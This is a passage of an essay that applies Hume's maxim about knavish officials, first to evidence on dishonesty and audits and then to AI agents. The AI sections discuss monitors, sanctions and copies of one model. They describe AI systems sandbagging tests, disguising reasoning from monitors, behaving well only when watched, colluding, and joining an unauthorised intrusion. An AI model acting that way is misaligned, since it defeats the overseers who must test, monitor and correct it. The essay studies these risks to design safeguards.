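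Students who scored above the median were 6.3 percentage points more likely than the others to want a government job, though this difference is significant only at the 10% level. The evidence is stronger across the full range of scores, where each increase of one standard deviation was associated with a rise of 4.2 percentage points in that likelihood. Students who kept more of a 50-rupee gift instead of giving it to charity were also more likely to want a government job.

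The dice game is useful to someone designing an institution only if people who cheat at it also cheat in office. Hanna and Wang therefore gave the task to 165 government nurses in the surrounding state of Karnataka. Hanna and Iqbal Dhaliwal had already tracked these nurses' attendance for another study, using surprise visits over more than two years. Nurses whose dice scores were above the median were fraudulently absent about 7 percentage points more often than the rest. A nurse's score did not predict whether the doctor at the same health centre turned up, so the result probably doesn't just reflect badly run clinics.

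The effect on recruitment is smaller than it may sound. If half of all students wanted government jobs, a 6.3-point gap would mean that 53% of those who wanted them had scored above the median, instead of 50%. That effect is much smaller than in the earlier hypothetical, where knaves were five times as likely as anyone else to seek office.

Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found the opposite pattern in Denmark, which regularly ranks among the least corrupt countries in the world. They surveyed 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. All of the country's deputy secretaries had a degree in one of these fields. In each of 40 rounds, a student thought of a number, watched a die roll on the screen, and only then reported the number. Reporting a correct guess earned an extra 2 kroner, about 33 cents.

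A student who cheats in a share *θ* of the rounds wins with probability 1/6 + (5/6)*θ*. The researchers can therefore estimate *θ* as (6/5)(*w* − 1/6), where *w* is the share of rounds the student wins. A student who wins half the rounds has probably cheated in about 40% of them. Students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 36% of the time on average, compared with 46% for the other students.

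Barfort and colleagues think money explains part of this. Students who gave more to charity cheated less and were more interested in public service. Those who cared most about pay cheated more and preferred private firms, which pay graduates better. These two motives account for about 30% of the link between honesty and wanting a public career. The researchers also asked students to choose between a public and a private job at nine pay gaps, and the answers suggest higher public salaries would attract more of the students who cheated. Raising public pay in Denmark to make bribes less tempting might therefore attract less honest applicants.

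Gans-Morse and colleagues (2021) ran similar experiments in Russia, where corruption is widespread, and found that students who wanted government careers cheated less and were less willing to bribe. Russia is therefore an exception to the pattern in which corrupt governments attract cheats and clean governments put them off, so that each kind perpetuates itself, and evidence from two countries could not establish that pattern in any case. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Tepe and Yair (2021) analysed an experiment in 40 countries in which researchers handed supposedly lost wallets to workers at reception desks. Public employees were as likely as private ones to contact the owner.

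Dishonesty varies much more between countries than between careers. In *Behavioral Dishonesty in the Public Sector*, Olsen, Hjorth and colleagues gave the same five-round guessing game to 1,091 male students in ten countries, all of whom wanted public-sector jobs. An honest student would win 0.8 rounds on average. Students in Denmark and Sweden reported 2.4 wins, which implies that they cheated about 38% of the time, while students in Egypt and Indonesia reported more than four, which implies at least 76%. The Danish sample had only 65 students and each win was worth a few cents, so the exact figures don't deserve much weight. But the difference between these countries is nearly four times as large as the difference Barfort and colleagues found between future officials and other students in Copenhagen. A designer who assumed the same share of knaves everywhere would make large errors in some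 of these countries.

### Knaves, honest people and everyone in between

The Danish data also show that people don't divide neatly into knaves and honest people. Barfort and colleagues estimate that 17–23% of their students cheated practically every time, as a knave would, and that 14–17% were practically honest. The rest, well over half, cheated in only some rounds. In Bangalore, only two of the 669 students reported a six every time. Some who cheated may have held back to avoid suspicion, but many probably wanted to gain a little and still think of themselves as fairly honest.

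These figures let us apply the argument about convex losses to real people. The average Danish student cheated in 42% of rounds, and the standard deviation across students was 39 percentage points. Suppose they all became officials and misbehaved at the same rates, and that harm grew with the square of misconduct, with someone who always cheats doing 1 unit of harm. The average harm would be 0.42² + 0.39², or about 0.33 units. Assuming that everybody was average would give an estimate of 0.18, and assuming that everybody was a knave would give 1. To get the right answer by treating all officials as alike, an analyst would have to assume that each cheats about 57% of the time, since 0.57² is about 0.33. Brennan and Buchanan were right that the designer should assume somewhat worse than average conduct, but in this case the right assumption is much closer to the average than to the knave.

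Students might behave differently once they had power and more to gain. Olsen and colleagues report that raising the reward for a lie in these games from a few cents to $50 has made little difference. This partly answers the worry about small stakes, but $50 is still a small temptation.

Holding office might also change people, as Hume's argument about parties predicts. The nurses who had worked longest for the government had higher dice scores, which could mean that government service had made them less honest. It could also mean that honest nurses had left, or that earlier recruits had always been different. *Public sector culture does not increase honest behavior*, which reports randomised trials in five countries, gives no evidence that the culture of public service makes people more honest.

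If honesty varies so much, it would help to select for it, as Pettit recommends. Hanna and Wang found that clever students cheated neither more nor less than others, so a civil-service examination would not change the honesty of those it admits. Asking people about corruption was no better, since nurses' opinions about bribery and success did not predict their attendance. In Denmark, Olsen and colleagues used a standard questionnaire on people's motives for public service, and future officials who scored above the median cheated 13 percentage points less than the others. But these students had nothing to gain from their answers, and a knave who knew that a job depended on the questionnaire would claim to want to serve the public. The dice task would have the same problem once applicants learned its purpose.

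### Audits in Indonesia and Brazil

The best evidence that checks restrain officials comes from Indonesian villages that received government money to build roads. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, compared each village's reported spending on its road with independent engineers' estimate of what it should have cost. A large gap suggested that somebody had inflated the prices or charged for materials that never reached the road. The experiment covered 608 villages in East and Central Java, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by the research network J-PAL.

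Normally the government audited about 4% of these projects. In villages that Olken chose at random, officials learned in advance that auditors would certainly come. Missing spending there was about 8 percentage points lower. On a road that costs 100 units, the extra auditing saves about 8 units on average, so it is worth having if it costs less than that. Olken concluded in the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* that the audits passed this test comfortably. Some of the 8 units is a transfer from thieves to the public and no gain to the country as a whole, but a designer who wants roads will reasonably count most of it.

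Olken also tried getting more villagers to help monitor the projects, but on average this did little. It reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials. One explanation is that a labourer knows what he was promised and loses money himself if he is cheated, whereas few people can tell how much gravel went into a road, and everyone shares the loss if there is too little. Hume and Madison would have expected a check to work better when the person operating it has a private reason to use it.

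Brazil's federal government has chosen municipalities by lottery and sent auditors to examine how their elected governments spent federal money. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) used the municipalities that were drawn more than once. According to a summary by Varella (2020), *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, there were 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so 292 were repeat visits. Because the choice was random, the researchers could test whether a past audit had made the local government more honest by the time the auditors came back.

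They found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. The 8% is a proportion of existing corruption, so the effect is smaller than the fall of 8 percentage points in Indonesia. If 30% of a budget were going missing, a fall of 8 percentage points would leave 22% missing, and a fall of 8% would leave 27.6%. The Indonesian officials also knew that auditors would examine the road they were building, while the Brazilian officials had been audited before and might not be audited again.

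Avis and colleagues then used a mathematical model of politicians' choices to estimate what had restrained them. In the published paper, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption* (2018), they attribute most of the reduction to politicians' fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution. This finding is less certain than the 8% because it depends on the model as well as on the lottery. If it is right, audits reduced corruption mainly through the threat of personal loss, which is how Hume's political writers proposed to govern knaves, and Madison's "auxiliary precautions" restrained politicians more than elections did.

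Audits could also change who wants office. Hanna and Wang suggest that making corruption less profitable might discourage dishonest people from applying, whereas Vermeule worries that strict rules drive away the public-spirited. If audits did discourage dishonest applicants, the break-even rule would understate the value of audits because it ignores the fall in the share of knaves. This benefit would be smaller in a country like Denmark, where cheats already prefer private firms.

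### When the monitor does the damage

In Java and Brazil, auditors looked at what officials had already done. Many governments also require officials to get approval before they spend money, which gives the approver some power over them. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on this arrangement with about 600 officers who bought ordinary supplies for public offices in the Pakistani province of Punjab. The researchers gave some officers more freedom from the officials who approved their purchases, offered others bonuses for good performance, and gave a third group both.

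Officers who received only the extra freedom paid about 9% less for goods of the same quality. They saved most where the monitor had tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. The bonuses had little effect on average, but they did lower prices where the monitor did not cause delays. This makes sense if an officer needs both a reason to look for a lower price and permission to act when he finds one. A bonus would give him the reason, but it would not help if the monitor held up his approvals.

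A bad monitor can be expensive. Suppose that requiring approval adds 9% to the price of everything an office buys, and that a knave would overcharge by 20% without it. If the requirement prevents 80% of this overcharging, it saves 16% on each knave's purchases, so it is worth having only if more than 9/16 of officers, or about 56%, are knaves. The real burden in Punjab may have been higher than 9%, because that figure is net of anything the officers stole with their new freedom.

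Some of the officers may well have taken kickbacks, but the government still did better by trusting them more, because its monitors were wasting more than the officers could steal. Hume asked what separate interest each body in a constitution has, and the designer has to ask the same about the monitor. If a monitor's superiors blame him for an improper purchase but give him no credit for a cheap one, he has good reason to keep asking for another document, and he can do great damage this way even if he is not a knave.

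*Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) found something similar in Nigeria. It combined engineers' assessments of how much of each of about 4,700 public projects had been finished with a survey of how the responsible organisations managed their staff. Completion rates were 18% higher where civil servants had one standard deviation more autonomy on the survey's scale, and 14% lower where organisations relied one standard deviation more on incentives and monitoring.

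The Nigerian figures are weaker evidence than the Pakistani ones because nobody assigned the Nigerian management practices at random. An organisation might monitor its staff closely because its projects keep failing, rather than the monitoring causing the failures. The figures still count against the idea that close control is safest wherever corruption is common, since most outsiders would have recommended close control in Nigeria.

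The findings from Java and Punjab are compatible because the auditors in Java visited a finished road and could not hold up the next one by refusing to sign. An official could avoid trouble with them by spending the money properly, but an official in Punjab who did the same could still wait months. The judges in Brennan's model of the courts have limited power too, and corrupt ones are tolerable only because they cannot act until someone brings them a case.

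Honest people may also do less to restrain knaves than Brennan's defence of checks requires, since it assumed that honest judges would act against an exploiter. In *The Limited Role of Prosocial Behavior in Preventing Others from Being Dishonest*, Bahník, Houdek and colleagues (2025) report that honest people's concern for others is too weak to stop dishonest people from taking positions of power, and that only a few honest people are prepared to combat dishonesty actively. If so, the earlier calculation should count as honest enforcers only those who will make the effort to enforce the rules, who may be far fewer than those who would not steal. Governments can partly solve this by paying people to enforce the rules, as with professional auditors.

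### Fines, taxes and goodwill

The most famous field evidence that a penalty can weaken good motives comes from Haifa, Israel, where six day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. Bowles (2008), in *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine “The Moral Sentiments”*, reports that parents were then late twice as often, and that their lateness did not fall when the centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks. Bowles thinks the fine turned lateness from an imposition on the teachers into something parents could buy.

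He adds that other interpretations are possible. One is that parents had been unsure what would happen if they were often late, and thought the teachers might complain or refuse to keep the child. They learned from the fixed fine that the worst they faced was a modest charge, and they remembered this after the fine was removed. On that account the parents were as considerate as before, but better informed. Both accounts give a designer reason to be wary of small fines, but they differ about large ones. A parent who has only learned the price will be punctual if the fine is high enough, while one who has lost her sense of obligation may also become less considerate in other ways.

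Bowles also describes an experiment by Juan Camilo Cardenas and colleagues with villagers in rural Colombia who depended on local forests for their living. In a game, each person chose how much to take from a shared resource. Taking more helped the individual but hurt the group. In the first eight rounds, people took an amount about halfway between the selfish choice and the one that was best for everybody. Some groups could then talk before each round, and they took less even though they could not make binding promises. Other groups faced inspections and a fine for taking more than was best for the group.

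At first, the groups that faced fines came close to the best outcome. But the expected fine was too small to make restraint profitable, and by the last three rounds they were behaving almost entirely selfishly. They gave up only a fifth as much money to protect the resource as the groups that could talk. Weak enforcement produced the same pattern in some of the laboratory games, but the players here were people whose livelihoods depended on a similar choice. The experiment was still a game, and it provides little evidence about the effect of a fine large enough to deter.

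Bowles also reports contrary evidence from experiments in 15 small societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and farmers. People from societies with more market trade made more generous offers to strangers. Markets run largely on self-interest, so arrangements that appeal to private interest evidently do not always make people less generous. He suggests that people who trade with strangers learn that they benefit from dealing fairly, and that others copy them.

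Frey's main evidence about constitutions comes from taxes in Switzerland. About a third of its 26 cantons were direct democracies in which citizens could vote on many laws, and another third were purely representative. Frey and colleagues report regressions that relate the share of income people concealed to the type of canton, allowing for tax rates, incomes, the number of older taxpayers, the frequency of audits and the size of fines. The data are 78 observations from 1965, 1970 and 1978. They report that the share of income concealed in the direct democracies was 7.7 percentage points below the average for all cantons, while the share in the representative ones was 4 points above it.

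The article probably overstates these gaps slightly. The coefficient in such a regression normally measures the difference between one group of cantons and all the others. If a third of the cantons conceal 7.7 points less than the other two-thirds, they are only about 5 points below the overall average. The results also list 41 degrees of freedom, which with nine estimated coefficients implies 50 observations instead of 78. The article does not explain this discrepancy.

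A bigger difficulty is that the cantons did not acquire their constitutions at random. Direct democracy was more common in German-speaking cantons, and places where people already trusted one another may have been readier to let everyone vote. Citizens who can vote on spending may also get services they are happier to pay for, which would make them more honest about tax even if nobody felt more trusted. The regressions show that honest taxpayers and direct democracy went together in Switzerland, as Frey's theory predicts, but several other theories predict the same thing.

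Frey and colleagues also conclude from the same regressions that one can't presume deterrence works. But they estimate that more frequent audits went with less concealment, and the estimate only just misses the usual standard of statistical significance, with a *t*-value of 1.98 where about 2 is needed. That is weak evidence for deterrence rather than evidence against it. Audits may also be more frequent in cantons where officials suspect more cheating, which would hide some of their effect. The experiments in Indonesia and Brazil avoid this problem because audits were assigned at random, and in both countries audits worked.

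Frey and colleagues also compare whole countries. They count the United States and Switzerland as having trusting tax systems and little evasion, and Germany, France and Italy as having distrustful systems and more evasion. The comparison is loose, partly because American employers deduct income tax from wages, a feature Frey and colleagues associate with distrust. The five countries also differ in so many other ways that comparing them cannot show whether trust produced honesty or followed from it.

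The audits in Java suggest that one check can displace another. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed Olken's data and separated the villages that faced an audit from those that did not. Getting villagers involved substantially reduced missing spending where no audit was due, but made no difference where one was. Olken's finding that participation had little effect on average seems to combine these two results.

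This is a kind of crowding out, but it need not involve any loss of virtue. A villager who knows that professional auditors are coming may sensibly decide to stop checking receipts himself. The practical consequences depend on whether he would start again if the audits stopped. If he would, the government has replaced one check with another and can switch back. But if the village has lost the habit, ending the audits could leave it less protected than it was before they began.

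The audit experiments also limit how much crowding out could have occurred. If audits made some officials in Java or Brazil resentful and less honest about money, the figures already include the resulting theft, and corruption still fell. Neither experiment measured the unrewarded effort that Frey also worries about, such as a village head's willingness to chase a late delivery or help a neighbour with a form. A large enough drop in such work could cancel the benefit of a check, and an audit of the accounts would not reveal it.

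## Whether the argument carries over to AI systems

Hume wrote about people in office, but AI systems now also act on other people's behalf. An *AI agent* uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, often without a person approving each one. It may write and run code, manage an inbox or place trades. Whoever decides what an agent may do must make some assumption about how it will behave. Applying Hume's maxim would mean assuming that the agent has no *good values*, meaning dispositions to act well even without rewards, penalties or monitoring.

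Someone who applies the maxim to AI might be making any of three claims. The most modest is that safety should not depend on an AI's good values alone. A stronger one is that every safeguard should work even if the AI has no good values. The strongest is that AI systems have no good values, or that instilling them is not worth the effort. A developer who accepts only the modest claim will try to train good values into a system and add checks in case the training fails, while one who accepts the strongest will rely on checks alone.

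### What a false premise can justify

People already apply the modest claim to most strangers. *AI and Trust* (Schneier on Security, 2023) observes that airline passengers trust the airline to put rested, well-trained pilots in its cockpits more than they trust any particular pilot. United Nations University argues that training AI to fit human preferences is not enough if the incentives around it reward bad behaviour. The break-even rule supports both points, because a check that takes few resources and guards against great damage is worth having even if a developer thinks her training nearly always works.

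Taken literally, the maxim also supports the claim that every safeguard must work on a knave, since a designer who follows it assumes a knave whenever he sets up a check. But some useful safeguards only work on an AI that means well. Suppose a developer loses 1 unit by asking an agent to report its own mistakes. An agent with good values reports them and saves her 10 units, while an agent without good values stays silent. If there is a 95% chance that the agent has good values, she gains 8.5 units on average by asking, and she would miss this gain if she used only safeguards that work on a knave. She shouldn't, however, count the request as protection against a bad agent.

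Hume himself did not apply the rule that strictly, since he relied on the "honest and disinterested part of the house" to help save the constitution. A more defensible version of the claim is that each serious danger needs at least one safeguard that works regardless of the AI's values.

The maxim is not evidence that AI systems are knaves. It supposes knavery only in order to design checks, and Hume himself called the premise "false in fact". Nor does it show that good values are useless or too expensive to instil. Developers who build checks still have a reason to instil good values, just as a householder who insures against fire still has a reason to repair the wiring.

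In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) comes close to saying that giving agents good values is not worth the effort. He argues that the remedy for misbehaving agents is a separation of powers, in which different parts of a system write the rules for a task, carry it out and judge the result, and "not better alignment of individual models". The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and Ruan belongs to the foundation whose blockchain would run the scheme. He still expects agents to internalise some norms. His evidence that agents often fail under attack supports adding institutions, but it doesn't show that better values would not also help.

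### Governing an AI through its interests

Hume proposed governing a knave through his private interest. This works only if others know roughly what he wants, such as money or promotion, and can give or withhold it. An AI without good values may be much harder to govern, because it might pursue a goal that no salary or fine affects, or have no stable goals at all. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) warns that it is unclear what current models "want", and that researchers should not assume these models respond to the same incentives as people.

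Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, analyse this ignorance with mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules that lead to a chosen result when agents have their own aims and private information. In their simplest setting, the right action depends on a fact *θ*. If the AI takes action *a*, the human loses (*a* − *θ*)². The AI acts as if its loss were (*a* − *θ* − *b*)², where *b* is its bias. An unrestricted AI that knows *θ* therefore chooses *θ* + *b*, and the human loses *b*².

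Their setting shows what Hume's remedy requires. If the designer knows *b*, she can charge the AI 2*b* for every unit of *a*, which makes *θ* the AI's best choice. The human then loses nothing, even though the AI is still biased. But if she knows only that *b* has mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the best flat charge is 2*μ*, which leaves an expected loss of *σ*². When the bias is equally likely to be 3 or −3, its mean is zero, so no flat charge helps and the expected loss stays at 9.

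For the charge to work, the AI must also care about it. If the AI gives the charge only a fraction *w* of the weight it gives its own aims, a charge of 2*b* leaves a loss of (1 − *w*)²*b*². The designer can correct for this by raising the charge to 2*b*/*w*, but if *w* is zero, no charge has any effect.

Bergemann and colleagues point out that, unlike a minister's pay, a reward to an AI need not cost money and has no natural upper limit. This helps most during training, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. After training, announcing a larger reward works only if the AI still acts to get it. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* suggests training models to respond to particular incentives. That could make them governable in Hume's sense, but only if the training worked, so the check would again depend on the AI having the dispositions its developers intended.

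The same difficulty affects *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), which proposes supplementing training with external governance. A public set of rules would give every agent a standing, such as active, warned, fined or suspended. One program would monitor the agents' actions and messages, and another would lower an agent's standing when that agent breaks a rule. If Δ*u* is the most any agent could gain by breaking a rule, a sanction *S* greater than Δ*u* makes obedience the better choice for every agent.

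That condition assumes the monitor catches every violation. If it catches only a share *q* of them, the sanction must satisfy *qS* > Δ*u*. For a gain of 10 units and a one-in-five chance of detection, *S* has to exceed 50. Pierucci and colleagues say their rules can work without anyone looking inside the agents, but both *S* and Δ*u* depend on the agent's goals. Someone who doesn't know those goals can't tell whether a suspension would be a loss of 50 units to the agent or no loss at all. An agent whose only goal is to finish its present task may lose nothing it values if its operators suspend it afterwards.

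Pierucci and colleagues argue for formal sanctions because AI systems may have no reliable equivalents of the moral commitment, emotion and concern for reputation that human institutions also rely on. This is a good reason not to rely on an AI's conscience. But fear of punishment is a human motive too, and an AI may lack it for the same reasons.

The second part of their proposal does not depend on the agent's motives. Suspending an agent removes some of its powers, so it can't use them whether or not it minds losing them. For an AI whose aims nobody knows, restrictions like this are a better basis for safety than sanctions, provided that the AI can't get round them and that they apply before it does serious harm. Pierucci and colleagues note that some uses need an immediate block because a gradual response would allow irreversible harm. Pettit's escalating penalties had the same weakness,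 since they also respond gradually.

Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, avoids the problem of unknown interests by applying the economics inside a single AI system. The design changes the incentives of the system's modules without changing their preferences. Modules for exploring, reasoning, storing knowledge, applying rules and adapting compete for computing resources, and those that perform well receive more. If a made-up answer would satisfy a user with little computation, the knowledge module detects that the answer conflicts with stored facts, and the modules responsible lose resources. Making things up therefore leaves them with fewer resources than working out the truth would.

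This is the closest of the recent proposals to Hume's own method. The designer knows each module's interest because he chose what it competes for, but he may still not know what the whole system will pursue. Chai admits that the modules might settle on bland answers that avoid every penalty and help nobody. He presents his design as a complement to ordinary training, and aims only to penalize misconduct and make it detectable and correctable. These are reasonable aims, though the hypothetical example doesn't show that a working system would achieve them.

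### Rivals who can see what is happening

In the constitution Hume described, the Crown could restrain the Commons because each had something the other wanted and knew what the other was doing. The people who check an AI may be slower than it and understand less of its work. If they use another AI as a monitor, they may trust a weaker system that they understand better, but it may miss what the stronger one does.

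Bergemann and colleagues show that a monitor can still be useful when it is less capable than the AI it watches. In one of their models, the monitor doesn't know the right action and may itself be biased, but it can observe the stronger AI's bias, for instance by reading its written reasoning. The designer gives the monitor a menu of reward schemes to choose from. With a suitable menu, the monitor does best by picking the scheme that leads the stronger AI to take the action the human wants, even though the designer doesn't know either bias. This works only if both respond to rewards and the monitor sees the stronger AI's bias accurately, so a strong AI that could disguise its reasoning would defeat this approach.

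A capable AI might also pretend to be less capable. Bergemann and colleagues model a designer who uses tests to decide how much freedom to give each AI. They assume that an AI can fail a test on purpose but can't pass one beyond its ability. If more capable AIs tend to be less biased, the designer can safely give more freedom to those that do well. No AI then gains by hiding its ability, and the designer does as well as if she knew each AI's ability and bias. If more capable AIs tend to be more biased, she would want to give more freedom to those that do badly, but the dangerous ones would fail on purpose to get it. Testing then doesn't help, and the best she can do is give every AI the same permissions.

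This result helps settle when to rely on screening, as Pettit recommends, and when to follow something closer to Hume's maxim. A single set of permissions treats every AI alike, as the maxim does, but the designer chooses the permissions by weighing how likely each degree of bias is, rather than by assuming the worst about every AI.

Checks by one AI on another are less reliable when both are copies of the same model. Törnberg (2026) warns in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that agents that look distinct may share systematic errors, so their agreement may be weak evidence. If two independent monitors each miss 10% of violations, together they miss 1%, but two copies with identical blind spots still miss 10%. Ruan's three branches would provide little separation if copies of one model staffed all of them. Copies may also share an aim, and would then lack the separate interests that,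 in Hume's account, make government bodies restrain one another.

### A character that training can change

Hume thought no plan of government could count on reforming people's character, but AI developers can try to shape a system's character before release by repeatedly training it, examining how it behaves and changing the training. No one writing a constitution has had that much influence over the character of future officeholders, so Hume's reason for not relying on character is weaker for AI.

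Developers can influence an AI system's training without controlling what it learns. Pierucci and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent learned to play a video game where a coin always lay at the far right. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the right and ignored it. Chai adds that a system trained to satisfy an evaluator may learn to look good instead of being good. A developer could therefore believe she had instilled honesty when she had instilled only something that resembled it in her tests.

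Even unreliable training can be worth its cost, because the developer pays for it once and every copy of the model benefits. In the earlier example of screening, halving the share of knaves cost 5 units per official. Suppose a training programme costs 50,000 units and reduces the probability that a model lacks good values from 5% to 2.5%. If the developer runs 100,000 copies, the training costs only half a unit per copy. The other figures are the same as before: an agent without good values does 1,000 units of damage, 80% of which can be prevented by a check costing 10 units, plus 200 units that no check can prevent.

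| Precautions | Expected loss per copy |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Training alone | 30.5 |
| Check alone | 30 |
| Both | 20.5 |

Even leaving out the damage that no check can prevent, adding the training would reduce the expected loss from 20 to 15.5, whereas screening in the same case brought no net benefit. The cost per copy is too small to show that instilling values isn't worth the effort, so anyone who claims this needs to argue that training hardly works. The table also shows why a developer should keep the check, since training that fails may fail in all 100,000 copies together.

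In Bergemann and colleagues' model, the best restrictions depend on both the average bias that training produces and how sure the designer is about it. They conclude that designers should work on values and controls together. Hume separates the two, supposing the worst about character and then designing the constitution. That makes sense when the designer cannot influence character, but the company that trains an AI system often also decides what it may do.

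Training may also change the debate about crowding out. An AI need not feel insulted at being monitored, so Frey's account of distrust may not apply. But developers could accidentally produce a similar effect if they penalised bad behaviour only where a monitor was present, because the AI might learn to behave well only when it detected one. Removing the monitor after training would not fix this, since the AI would never have acquired the right values. The remedy would be to vary the monitoring during training and test how the AI behaves without it.

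### What the rules leave out

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection to governing AI entirely by incentives. It starts from the economic theory of incomplete contracts, which studies agreements that can't specify what to do in every future situation. A contract may have to treat two situations alike because nobody can distinguish them reliably enough to enforce different terms. If the best action differs between them, any rule that covers both will be wrong for at least one.

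Their example is a software project that two companies give to their AI agents. A contract can make each agent contribute something, but it can't make them work hard, because their effort can't be observed. Suppose each company earns 3 if both agents work hard and 1 if neither does. If only one works hard, its company earns 0 and the other earns 4. A selfish agent slacks whatever the other does, so if both agents are selfish, each company earns 1.

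Huang and colleagues call an agent prosocial if it also gives weight to everyone's welfare. It maximises *u* + *λW*, where *u* is its own payoff, *W* is the sum of all payoffs and *λ* is the weight it gives to that sum. In the example, an agent that slacks gains 1 for its own company and reduces the total by 2, whatever the other agent does. It therefore works hard if 2*λ* > 1, or *λ* > ½. Since the sum includes its own payoff, the agent needs to value a dollar for the other company at only a little more than a third of a dollar for its own, so moderate concern for others is enough to solve a problem that the contract can't.

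Huang and colleagues prove that no available rule can close this gap for selfish agents, but this follows almost immediately from their assumption that, in some situations, none of the available rules makes the best action a rational choice for such agents. The importance of the result depends on how often those situations occur. Huang and colleagues accept that it does not hold if contracts cover everything, or if rewards for the right outcome have no limit. Bergemann and colleagues reach much more optimistic results because they allow unlimited rewards that depend on the true state of the world. Someone deciding between the two should consider what an actual monitor can observe.

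I expect the gap to be common in work that people delegate because they can't specify it.

Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* gives the example of a city planner who points out a flood risk nobody asked her to consider. A rule can penalize her for hiding the risk once someone asks about it, but it can hardly list everything she ought to notice. An AI without good values would not offer this kind of help, however well the rules restrained it.

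Rules are still needed even when agents have good values. In simulations with language models, Huang and colleagues found that prosocial instructions helped under every kind of contract they tried, but that one selfish agent could ruin a cooperative group. They therefore want a way to verify that an agent is prosocial before others rely on it. Anna has a similar problem, since she would cooperate if she could tell which of her partners would do the same.

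In the talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) argues that developers should pay more attention to the norms that groups share and to the institutions that decide what those norms require. She thinks a written constitution for an AI is not enough, because phrases such as "due process" mean little until courts or other bodies resolve disputes about them. She wants AI systems to be able to enter an unfamiliar group and work out what it accepts, partly by noticing what its members punish.

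This ability would help a well-meaning AI avoid breaking a rule it had never encountered, but it would help a knave just as much, since he also needs to know what people will punish. Hadfield's proposal therefore deals with ignorance of norms better than with indifference to them. A designer who worries about indifference still needs either an AI with good values or effective checks on it.

### Who writes the rules, and whether they work on AI

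Proposals to govern AI through institutions also face the objection that knaves would write bad rules and neglect to enforce them. Chai acknowledges that a legislator may write loopholes for his supporters, that companies may capture their regulator, and that an AI's designers have interests and blind spots too. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) adds that incentives lose their effect as participants adapt to them, so someone has to keep revising the rules.

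People could read the logs and judge violations for a small number of agents. As agents multiply, developers will want AI systems to do this work, and those systems must report honestly what they find. A developer who had given up on instilling good values would have to control each monitor with another monitor. Supporters of the institutional approach therefore have an additional reason to train at least some AI systems to be honest.

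Törnberg argues that principles from human institutions are only a starting point and need new tests on AI agents. Many institutions rely on lasting identities and reputations, but an operator can copy an agent, replace it or change its settings. A threat to an agent's reputation achieves little if a copy can take over. Törnberg would therefore hold identifiable people or organisations responsible and keep records of which model did what. This partly restores the conditions of Hume's argument, because the operator has money and a reputation to lose even if the agent does not.

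Törnberg illustrates the approach with scientific publishing. Operators would earn credits when their agents reviewed others' work and spend them when their agents submitted papers. But agents might write shallow reviews or collude to collect credits, so he proposes reviewing the reviews and comparing different rules experimentally. Researchers could run the same models on the same tasks under two sets of rules, which they can't do with Swiss cantons. He designed and runs a journal that applies some of these principles, so other researchers should try to replicate any favourable results. His main point is still right, since evidence about nurses and mayors can suggest which rules to try on AI agents but can't establish that those rules work.

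### Whether ordinary decency would be enough

Someone might accept all this and still think AI systems need only the ordinary decency of a good colleague and the kinds of checks that restrain people. Most human institutions rely on roughly this combination. It is probably enough for an agent that books travel or drafts letters, because its mistakes are small and someone can correct them.

The case is weaker for agents with more power. The students who cheated in some rounds but not others showed that human decency is imperfect, and societies tolerate this partly because people's lapses are largely independent. Suppose each of 1,000 officials has a 1% chance of abusing his position, and harm grows with the square of the number who do so at the same time. If they act independently, about 10 do so and the expected harm is about 110 units. If they are copies that either all abuse their positions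 or all refrain, the expected harm is 1% of 1,000², or 10,000 units. That is about 90 times as much, even though each copy is as decent as each official. Real copies would face different situations and might not all fail together, but a designer shouldn't assume they will fail independently.

Hume's doubts about parties also apply to AI. He thought decent people would do things for their side that they would never do for themselves. In July 2026, as Törnberg recounts, about 700 AI agents joined an unauthorised intrusion after agents meant to work in isolation began to coordinate. A decent person may also break a rule because she is sure that breaking it will save lives. An AI with the same confidence and much greater abilities could do a great deal of harm if it were wrong. Human decency doesn't guarantee a willingness to accept correction, so powerful agents also need to be disposed to accept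 it even when they think they know better.

Giving AI systems decent values and also placing checks on them is still a much better plan than relying on checks alone. The plan fails when developers give an AI powers that no sensible constitution would give even to a decent person. The remedy in those cases is to limit the AI's powers as well as improve its values.

### The people who build and regulate AI

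The maxim applies directly to the people in charge of AI systems, whether or not it applies to the systems themselves. These people have the interests Hume had in mind, including money, status and power, and institutions have established ways to grant and withhold these. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) models a regulator who designs the rules and companies that provide AI models and respond to those rules. Hume's maxim would also have us suppose that the regulator may be a knave.

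A government that wants outsiders to audit these companies can ask for voluntary promises or require the audits by law.

An invented example shows why this difference matters. Suppose two of ten developers are knaves who would each do 1,000 units of damage, and an audit costs 10 units and prevents 80% of a knave's damage. If audits are voluntary and only the eight honest developers get them, the knaves do 2,000 units of damage and the audits cost 80, for a total loss of 2,080. If audits are mandatory for all ten, the knaves do 400 units of damage and the audits cost 100, for a total loss of 500.

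Voluntary promises may still do some good. An audit can find an honest company's mistakes, and a company that wants to be careful may feel safer doing so once its rivals have promised to be careful too. But companies have little reason to rely on a rival's promise if the rival can break it with little penalty. The audits in Brazil seem to have worked mainly because politicians feared prosecution and similar consequences, which is a reason to make audits mandatory if the government enforces the law.

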